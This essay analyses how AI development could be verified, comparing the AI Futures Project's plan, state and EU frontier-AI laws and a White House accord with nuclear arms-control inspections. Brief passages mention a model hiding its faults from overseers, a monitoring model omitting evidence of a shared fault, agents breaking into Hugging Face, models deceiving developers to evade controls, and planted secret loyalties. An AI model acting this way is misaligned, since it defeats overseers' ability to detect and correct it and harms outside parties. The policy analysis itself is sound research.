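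But looser rules leave more disputes to settle later. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with models that keep learning while in use, and outsiders quickly notice. American officials want to ban the technique and Chinese officials don't, so the two presidents threaten and bargain until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that handling them case by case would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest something better. Even if he is right, the plan would shift some of the work from inspectors to negotiators.

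### Would enough people look?

Open logs are useful only if qualified people read them. Suppose companies log 100,000 experiments a month, and 2,000 outside experts each study ten. If they choose at random, the chance that somebody studies any particular experiment is

1 − e^(−20,000/100,000) ≈ 18%.

Readers are unlikely to choose experiments at random. If 90% of their effort goes to the 1,000 best-known experiments, the chance that any given one of the others is read falls to about 2%. A violation spread over 100 obscure experiments would still have an 87% chance of attracting at least one reader. But if each reader would recognise the violation only one time in ten, the chance of detection is back to 18%. All these numbers are invented to illustrate why a large audience doesn't guarantee a thorough search.

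In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, open-source software that many of the world's secure websites relied on. The flaw had been there for two years, even though anyone could read the code.

Rival companies would probably be the most eager readers of the disclosed research, because they have the expertise and they gain if a competitor has to stop. But they have much less reason to complain about a dangerous practice they all share, and the AI Futures Project expects them to be biased against rules for the whole industry.

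AI systems could read far more than people can, and the plan relies on them to search the logs. But Kokotajlo himself warns that a capable model might hide its faults until it no longer needs to. If the model that searches the logs has the same fault as the model under study, it might leave out evidence of that fault.

Even readers who missed nothing in the logs would depend on the logs being complete. American and Chinese auditors would have to use monitoring devices to make sure that each data centre recorded everything it did. The public would therefore rely on a much smaller group to check that the declaration was complete. The AI Futures Project argues that open training records would almost rule out secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to favour a company or a government. But a developer could still try to plant one through training data that outsiders aren't allowed to read.

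Openness could also discourage some useful research. The AI Futures Project concedes that a company might avoid studying its models' misbehaviour if it could not keep embarrassing results private. Outsiders reading the logs would then not learn of the misbehaviour, because nobody had looked for it.

### Research outside the declared data centres

The public could not see what happened on a hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. It calculates that a government using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

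The 98.5% figure looks optimistic given the scale of chip smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median equals about 6% of the computing capacity for inference that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 30%. If 6% of a country's chips were missing from the sales records, inspectors would have to find three quarters of them to reduce the gap to 1.5%. The Chinese government might know where many of the smuggled chips are, but inspectors would have to rely on it to disclose them.

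In the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2029, out of about 200 million worldwide. The project's computing power is still nearly a third of what Epoch estimates OpenAI had in 2025. The project could also read every algorithm published from the open data centres. Total transparency would therefore make cheating harder at the declared sites but would help anyone who cheats elsewhere, where verification may already be weakest.

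Some research needs little computing power and might never be run in a declared data centre. Alexander accepts that once anyone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's equipment, such an agreement becomes impossible, because anyone could hide a few machines.

### Total transparency and three alternatives

The AI Futures Project compares total transparency with three alternatives. Under "filtered transparency", auditors from both countries see the research, but the public gets only reports that both sides have approved. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors stay on site and are not allowed to send information out. The third alternative is to halt large-scale AI research, much as MIRI proposes.

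| Option | What the parties disclose | What inspectors check at declared sites | Large training runs | Share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Nearly all research, to everyone | That logs are complete and weights stay inside | Continue within agreed limits | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Research to both countries' auditors, and edited reports to the public | The same, and that reports don't reveal too much | Continue within agreed limits | About 47% |
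| Algorithmic security | Research to auditors who stay on site | The same, and that no person or message carries research out | Continue within agreed limits | About 14% |
| Halt | Where the chips are and what they do | That nobody uses them for large-scale AI research | Stop | No new algorithms to leak |

The percentages are very rough guesses from people who say they are not security experts. Filtered transparency does only moderately better than publishing everything because researchers can leave the site with an algorithm in their heads. Algorithmic security confines them to the site to prevent this, but governments must then rely on the judgement of auditors who can explain very little of what they saw.

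A halt looks like the easiest option to inspect because the rule is simple. Inspectors could compare declared uses of computing power with what they find on physical visits, without reading anyone's code. They would still have to tell training from ordinary service to customers, but they would not have to judge whether a particular training run was safe. The drawback is that nobody gets new models. All four options still require a search for hidden chips.

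The AI Futures Project believes each of the four would let the United States and China verify an agreement without trusting each other. It prefers total transparency chiefly because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects, and thinks governments would make better decisions if outside experts could see the evidence. Its second reason is that openness would make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. Cheaper inspection is a further benefit.

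Plan A's cost estimate covers mainly equipment and leaves out the time that thousands of outsiders would spend reading logs. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. After that, verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one costing $10 billion. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop, whereas Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of work. A developer could get a first measurement of the savings from disclosure by opening the logs of an old training run, planting a few violations, and timing how long outsiders and professional auditors took to find them.

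### What companies and the United States would lose

Cotra favours total transparency, but writes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to essentially wipe out their intellectual property. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose this transparency. It also sees an advantage in the loss of intellectual property, because a company that can't keep a better algorithm to itself has less reason to race for one. Companies would still own their data centres and could sell access to their models. They might still race if being first by a few months were profitable enough.

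The United States would also give up much of its lead over China, which the critique puts at perhaps eight months, in exchange for a slowdown it could verify. Kokotajlo wants the agreement to be reversible, so the plan calls for destroying the data centres built under it if it collapses. This would stop either side from resuming the race with far more computing power than before. But published algorithms could not be made secret again, so the United States would not recover its lead in methods.

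Published methods would also reach people outside the agreement, who could use them to improve models whose weights are already public. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also by Alexander, the plan would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 but would not try to track down the old ones. The AI Futures Project would also steer developers towards larger training runs and improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks. That would slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it might also move progress into the training data, part of which outsiders can't inspect.

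### Watching chips and their users

Alexander compares the rules for chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, but people could keep their phones and laptops. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's supply, more than anyone could assemble in secret.

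This addresses concerns about who may own a chip better than concerns about what governments could read. The critique points out that monitors would have physical access to the unencrypted text that passes between people and AI models. The plan lets some customers use models without anyone storing their conversations, but caps this service at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. It would allow up to 100 billion H100 equivalents without that protection, a million times as many. According to the critique, nothing in the plan would force governments to respect even this small exemption.

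One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private, and that most alternatives would make surveillance worse because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI. But more customer privacy would leave inspectors with less evidence that a data centre was really serving customers.

### Would either government agree?

Alexander argues that China would accept the plan because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. According to the critique, China's leaders probably do not expect to lose, and both governments would hesitate to let a rival cripple their computing, since the rival might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. One of the plan's authors conceded that the case that China would be interested would be much weaker if China caught up, but thought that the United States would then have more reason to want an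 agreement.

Semafor's *View* said the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Those who proposed it give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Cotra expects governments will most likely have to settle for a narrower system built on outside auditors, and she regards METR's work inside AI companies as a prototype for it.

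## Frontier AI laws: filings first, audits later

No government has adopted Plan A, but three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose some of what they do. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. California SB 53 (2025) took effect in January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also starts in 2027, but its independent audits don't begin until 2028.

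The documents developers file under these laws are limited declarations. Most are summaries, and American developers publish many of them without giving an inspector the underlying records.

### What developers must disclose

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later rounds of training, and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

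When the company releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

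Article 53 of the AI Act instead requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice (European Commission, 2025), whose signatories promise to keep this documentation up to date.

| Subject | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
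|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Published summaries of risk assessments | Test results, on request |
| Training computation | No figure required | Amount of computation and training time, on request |
| Training data | Nothing | A public summary, with more detail on request |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk, normally every three months | No regular filing |

The states don't require a developer to disclose its training computation, although that figure decides whether the law applies. If a company concludes that its model took slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, outsiders have nothing to check. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether anyone but the developer could verify who is covered. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered, which should at least make a missing company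 easier to notice.

The EU documentation is closer to a nuclear inventory because it contains quantities. The European Commission can prescribe how developers calculate computing and energy figures, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Developers must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The public sees much less, mainly a training data summary that follows the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

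### Who may check the filings

| Law | Who can check | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | The attorney general, who can demand records and sue; emergency officials review incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same, except that a financial regulator reviews reports and can add filing rules | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | An independent auditor every year from 2028; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
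| European Union | The Commission, with access to documents, models and source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these don't establish whether a developer complies, evaluate the model. A developer with good records can therefore avoid some of the more intrusive checks, although the Commission may also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk. It can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

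The AI laws of California and New York give officials no comparable powers. Neither law provides for routine inspections or for officials to test a model, though other state laws let both attorneys general demand a company's records during an investigation, before they sue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included a third-party audit, which the final law omits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that an amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

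Illinois kept the audit requirement, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as part of a broader shift beyond documents that developers write about themselves. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor experienced in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and take no notes or copies.

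The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any important deviations and assesses its internal controls. The part of the law the audit covers also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has reason to ask whether the developer's statements are true, as well as whether it published them on time. But the law doesn't tell the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company that sets itself a weak limit and stays within it should pass.

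Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer chooses what to redact, but only for reasons the law allows, such as trade secrets and security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. An Illinois auditor thus reports to the company under audit, unlike an IAEA inspector, who reports to the agency.

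### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. It calls for four layers of control: systems that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those systems, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

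Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text and regards the outside auditor as a real addition, because no company would admit to lacking internal controls or a team to check them. He is less impressed by the board committee, since OpenAI already had one when its agents attacked Hugging Face. He concludes that either the company kept the committee uninformed or the committee failed to act.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the companies don't have to publish what they intend. An auditor could still find serious faults, but outsiders would have no earlier statement to compare with the findings. The signatories agreed to develop common standards, which might eventually provide such a statement. The accord also sets no deadline for the first audit and no rules about the auditor's access or financial interests.

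### Six statements from an invented filing

A statement is checkable if an auditor can describe in advance a finding that would contradict it. The invented statements below cover the kinds of information that the state laws require in a transparency report.

| Developer's statement | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| An outside group tested the model for ten working days before release. | Records: the contract, access logs and release date |
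| Managers approved the release after receiving all the test results. | Records: the dated results and the approval |
| The model completed 12% of our hacking tasks, below our limit of 30%. | Records to confirm the score, and access to the model to see whether it could do better |
| Our filters stop 98% of requests for help with biological weapons. | Access to the model and its filters |
| We take appropriate steps to manage the remaining risks. | Nothing would settle it |
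| The model does not significantly increase catastrophic risk. | Nothing would settle it, unless the developer defines "significantly" |

The auditor can check the first two statements quickly if the company kept dated records. Checking the hacking score takes more than records, because the score depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. If the model has a 12% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, allowing three independent attempts would raise its expected score to about 32%, above the limit.

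To test the filters, the auditor might send 100 dangerous requests. If the filters really stop only 90%, the chance that no more than two requests get through is about 0.2%, so the auditor would almost certainly notice the exaggeration. If they stop 96%, the chance is about 23%, and she would need a larger test. The requests would also need to resemble what a determined attacker would write.

An inspector can't check the last two statements, even if they are sincere. The developer could replace the fifth with a promise to cut off a model's internet access within an hour of any alert about an attempted break-in. An auditor could then compare the times of alerts and cutoffs in the logs. But precise wording doesn't guarantee a fair picture. As METR found with Anthropic's public risk report, a company can truthfully say that an estimate is below a threshold without revealing how close it is.

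The state laws help the auditor by fixing some claims early. If a company publishes its 30% limit before it tests a model, it can't quietly raise the limit after a bad result, because it must publish and justify any material change to its framework. But it has 30 days to do so. It could raise the limit, release the model the next day and disclose the change four weeks later, so the auditor would learn of the change after the public already had the model.

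The laws do less to preserve the evidence. A developer must keep anything it redacts from a published document for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to keep test logs or earlier versions of the model. Illinois auditors will have a right to the material they need, but they can't examine what the company has already deleted. The Illinois law also requires machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", which should make it easier to compare filings, but not to test any one of them.

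### SB 53's first year

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The title comes from a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the law. Under this principle, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise, and public bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues value SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They say California still has to decide which companies to cover, how much detail a framework needs and how to sort incident reports. They say it also needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

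So far, the law does more to support trust than verification. It protects employees who report dangers or violations, whose reports may be the best way to learn what a company left out, but it gives officials no new right to inspect the company or test its models. Singer and colleagues know both government and the AI industry well. Since they did the work, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

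According to the Institute for Progress, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Most events that count as a "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and this counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If agents break into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident may not qualify. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

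Other critics have broader objections. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and finds that it matches them only partially or vaguely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law would also need to grant emergency powers, because warning of an imminent catastrophe does little good if the government can't act on it.

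It is too early to judge how accurate the filings are or how well the states enforce the rules. California's first public report on incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. All three states will anonymise and combine the details, so companies may learn that incidents are becoming more common, but they won't be able to tell which rival's framework failed.

### The case for fuller filings

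The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish much more about how they use AI to automate their own research. This includes how often people review the work of AI systems, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, what data companies train on and how they divide their computing power. Almost none of this is compulsory today. The institute notes that companies used to publish more, as when OpenAI described the design, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020.

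It would nevertheless leave most of these disclosures voluntary. It proposes that Congress require only information about how companies manage risk, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. One bill it supports, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover internal models that, without prompting, show they can materially speed up AI research. Leaving the other disclosures voluntary would spare companies a large legal burden but make them somewhat less useful to inspectors. A company that chooses which figures to publish can stop when they become embarrassing, and an auditor can't call the missing figures a violation.

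Fuller filings could expose trade secrets. Anthropic made this argument when it redacted METR's evidence about the acceleration of Anthropic's research. The Institute for Progress replies that leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in what each company is doing outweighs the commercial harm. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Its reply is more convincing for totals and trends than for the code and data an auditor needs to test them, so companies would still have to give the auditor that code and data in confidence.

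A filing that explains which attacks get past a company's filters would help attackers as well as inspectors. The states therefore exempt the most sensitive reports from public-records laws and restrict which officials can read them. These rules protect the information only if the states' own computers are secure.

Companies also complain about paperwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. But the three laws are so similar that DLA Piper sees a de facto national standard, and a company can reuse most of one state's filing in the others. Illinois' audits haven't started, so nobody knows what they will cost. Even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that needs one less than 0.2% of its revenue.

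The penalties may make filings less useful. A large developer breaks the state laws if it fails to follow its own framework. A company that promises ten days of outside testing for every model commits a violation if it once manages only eight, while a company that promises "appropriate" testing can do two days and probably avoid a violation. Lawyers who want to limit liability will recommend the vaguer wording, and an Illinois auditor would have little basis for objecting to it.

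New York's law offers a partial remedy. It requires companies to describe their safeguards "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law, and lets the regulator add reporting requirements. The regulator could ask every company to state a number for each danger threshold and the date by which the company will test for it. Companies could still choose lenient numbers, but an auditor could determine whether they had kept to them.

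## Where the arms-control analogy holds and where it fails

The AI laws are too new to have much of a record, and most of the technical proposals have none, but the older cases give some idea of what to expect. The table compares what each party declared, what other evidence existed, how long inspectors took and what they still did not know.

| Case | Declared | Independent evidence | Time to a conclusion | Remaining doubt |
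|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991 | Nuclear material and plants, but not the former weapons programme | Measurements of the uranium, checked against old plant records | 10 to 22 months on the material, 19 years on the whole state | A discrepancy of unpublished size |
| Iraq, 1991 | At first a denial, later thousands of pages | Dust samples, hidden papers, a defector | About 6 years on nuclear work; none on anthrax before the 2003 invasion | Whether biological and chemical weapons remained |
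| North Korea, 1992 | 90 grams of plutonium | Isotopes in dust and waste, satellite photographs | Months to find a contradiction; no total ever | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs |
| Syria, 2013 | 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production facilities | Later attacks, samples, papers found after the regime fell | None after 13 years | 19 open issues in May 2026 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 7,771 items at 161 sites | Satellites | 2 months for the baseline | Missiles at undeclared sites |
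| New START, 2011 | Missiles, bombers and warheads, with constant updates | Satellites | Continuous until inspections stopped in 2020 | Warhead numbers since then |
| Anthropic's research speed, 2026 | Internal data, a private risk report | METR's own interviews and calculations | 11 weeks | A multiple anywhere from 1.3 to 3 |
| State AI laws, 2026 | Mostly summaries of risk | Little before Illinois' audits in 2028 | None yet | Most claims untested |
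| Declared training runs (proposed) | Code, data and checkpoints | Repeated segments, chip inventories | No full trial | Hidden chips, well-made false records |

Inspectors finished quickest with the INF baseline, where they only had to count and measure declared objects that still existed. METR was nearly as quick, but it had to interpret its evidence, and its result still had a wide range even with full access to the data. The table can't isolate the effect of the declarations, because governments that declared fully also tended to cooperate in other ways.

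### What inspectors can still count

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. AI chips are the nearest equivalent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, points out that chips are physical, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms. Few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large cluster needs a power supply that is hard to hide.

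AI is easier to inspect than old uranium in one respect, because an inspector with a good record of a training run can repeat part of it.

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control overcame. He roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections. He also found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear inspectors started with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand quickly.

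But a limited system would have gaps. The IAEA's early system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and policymakers strengthened it only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Baker's argument also depends on someone developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

Past treaties also suggest that who does the inspecting would depend on how many countries join. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore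 probably be verified more like the INF Treaty, under which the two sides inspected each other, and a worldwide one more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which uses IAEA inspectors.

One proposal for a worldwide treaty would create a new agency to monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services continuously and inspect sites when something looks wrong. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would avoid the problem that has left the IAEA's special inspections almost unused, but false alarms would also trigger inspections.

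Staffing such an agency would be harder than staffing the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But many inspectors would only count chips, and even if all 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate earned $500,000, their pay would total $116 million a year, about 1% of the price of one $10 billion data centre. Keeping inspectors whom the inspected companies want to hire may be harder than paying them.

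### Copies, traces and shared machines

Inspectors watched the superpowers destroy missiles under the INF Treaty, and a destroyed missile could not be used again. If a developer deletes a forbidden model in front of an inspector, the inspector still doesn't know whether other copies exist. A one-terabyte model can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Libya's bomb drawings could also be copied, but nobody could build a bomb from them without uranium or plutonium. Running a copied model requires chips, though far fewer than training it did, and a single server may be enough.

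Software also lacks the built-in clock that exposed North Korea's false date. Anyone who controls a computer can change the date on a file, so an inspector can trust a record's date only if the developer deposited a hash of the record elsewhere at the time.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the IAEA has always inspected equipment that can serve either power stations or bombs. But uranium enriched for a bomb differs measurably from reactor fuel. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether the model it trains will design drugs or break into hospital computers, so an inspector has to examine the code, the data or the finished model.

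Inspectors also have less time. In some countries the IAEA can allow up to a year to detect the theft of spent fuel, but a trained model is ready to use as soon as the run ends. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

Suppose a forbidden run takes 60 days. Inspectors examine the chips every 90 days and always recognise a forbidden run, but they need 30 days to analyse what they collect. If the run starts at a random time, they have a one in three chance of finding out before it ends. A developer that knew the schedule could start just after one visit and finish a month before the next. If inspectors came every 30 days and had results in five, they would always find out in time, but would make three times as many visits. Daley therefore wants chips to report on their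 use while a run is under way. He also wants a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

### How a FLOP threshold ages

The IAEA has used the same 8 kilograms of plutonium as its yardstick for decades. A threshold in FLOP goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If the computation needed halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer can match a model that once took *C* operations with only

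*C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that *h* was about eight months for language models, with a likely range of five to 14 months. The table applies this estimate to 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. It assumes H100 chips running at 40% of full speed for 90 days.

| Halving time | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 10^26 | 32,000 |
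| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 220 |

Epoch based its estimate on models from 2012 to 2023, and the current rate may be faster. METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although that includes gains from sources other than algorithms, such as more computing power. If algorithms alone improved twice as fast as Epoch's central estimate, 63 chips would be enough after three years.

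A fixed threshold may cover more training runs each year, because companies keep spending more on computing. But it gradually stops covering the kind of model lawmakers had in mind when they chose it. Daley adds that developers can now give a model new abilities without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers. He regards training computation as a useful warning sign for now, but not as a measure of what a model can do.

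Baker suggests that governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller projects. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 32,000 H100s draw about 45 megawatts, while 1,400 draw about two. Inspectors would also have to check more entries on a developer's list. In the earlier example, a forbidden run took up ten of the 1,000 entries, so 259 checks gave a 95% chance of finding it. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, an equally capable model would fit into less than half of one entry after three years. The inspector would then need to check 950 entries for the same chance of finding it, unless the developer divided the list more finely.

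Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous AI research, which would slow the ageing at its source. But testing an idea for a better algorithm may take very few chips, so such research would be harder for inspectors to detect than a large training run.

### Access that reassures and exposes

Even if inspectors knew what to look for, governments might refuse them access. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who ask why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. This tradeoff is worst when satellites can't show whether a state is complying and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work go on together.

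In simple terms, let *m* be the least access that would satisfy the inspecting state and *M* the most that the other state will allow. They can agree only if

*m* ≤ *M*.

The INF Treaty kept *m* low by limiting inspectors to spaces big enough to hold a listed item. In Iraq, the government's lies raised *m* until inspectors wanted to enter the offices of Saddam Hussein's guards. Iraq's fear of spying also lowered *M*.

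Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of the conflict depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's forbidden uses from its permitted ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look like little else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley notes that negotiators failed to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. He thinks the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

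He places large AI clusters between these two examples. A cluster is nearly as easy to see from outside as a silo, but the work inside is as hard to identify as the contents of a fermenter. The same chips may serve a company's customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and how busy they were. From the answers, she could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and where the bottlenecks were.

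### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

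Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. A hypothetical example shows what a seismologist could have contributed. Suppose instruments record 20 unexplained tremors in a year, two of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would give them a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven would give them 59%. If other evidence narrowed the list to eight tremors, including both tests, the chances would rise to 64% and 100%, since seven inspections would leave only one tremor unvisited. Better instruments could have made three inspections more effective than seven were before, but each government would still have had to decide whether a 64% chance was enough to protect it.

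Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that governments decide what counts as "adequate" verification through politics. Measurements narrow the range of reasonable answers, but not to a single one. She also describes how people on both sides of a debate use real uncertainty to their advantage. For example, a state could muffle the shock of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and said any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed, and the consequences for a state that got caught.

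Governments negotiating a limit on AI training would have to make similar choices. They would need to decide how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how soon, and with what probability. They would also need to decide whether to count ten small runs in ten countries as one. Someone who opposed any agreement could keep raising new ways to cheat, some of which would be real.

### Does each remedy make another problem worse?

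Daley's central claim is that these problems reinforce one another in AI. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. Each state fears spying, so it restricts the data it provides. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

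Better technology may not make agreement easier, because an inspector with a better AI system can learn more from the same data, including secrets. A log of when chips were busy might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspector could also store the data and analyse it again in ten years. Suppose she needs seven units of access and her host would allow eight. If a new tool reduces her need to five, but the host fears the tool and will now allow only four, they can no longer reach an agreement.

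Daley shows convincingly which way each reaction pushes, but not how strong the reactions are. The outcome depends on their strength, which nobody has measured for AI. Suppose a state withholds ten units of data, and the dispute that follows leads it to withhold five more, then two and a half, and so on. The total approaches 20, and the two sides may still reach an agreement. If each reaction is nine tenths as large as the last, the total approaches 100. If each is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit.

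The older treaties give examples of both outcomes. Iraq fell into something like Daley's spiral. The United States and Russia escaped it by moving from START to New START, which ended permanent monitoring at a missile factory and relied more on notifications. But this is a weak precedent for AI, because missiles are much easier to tell apart than computations.

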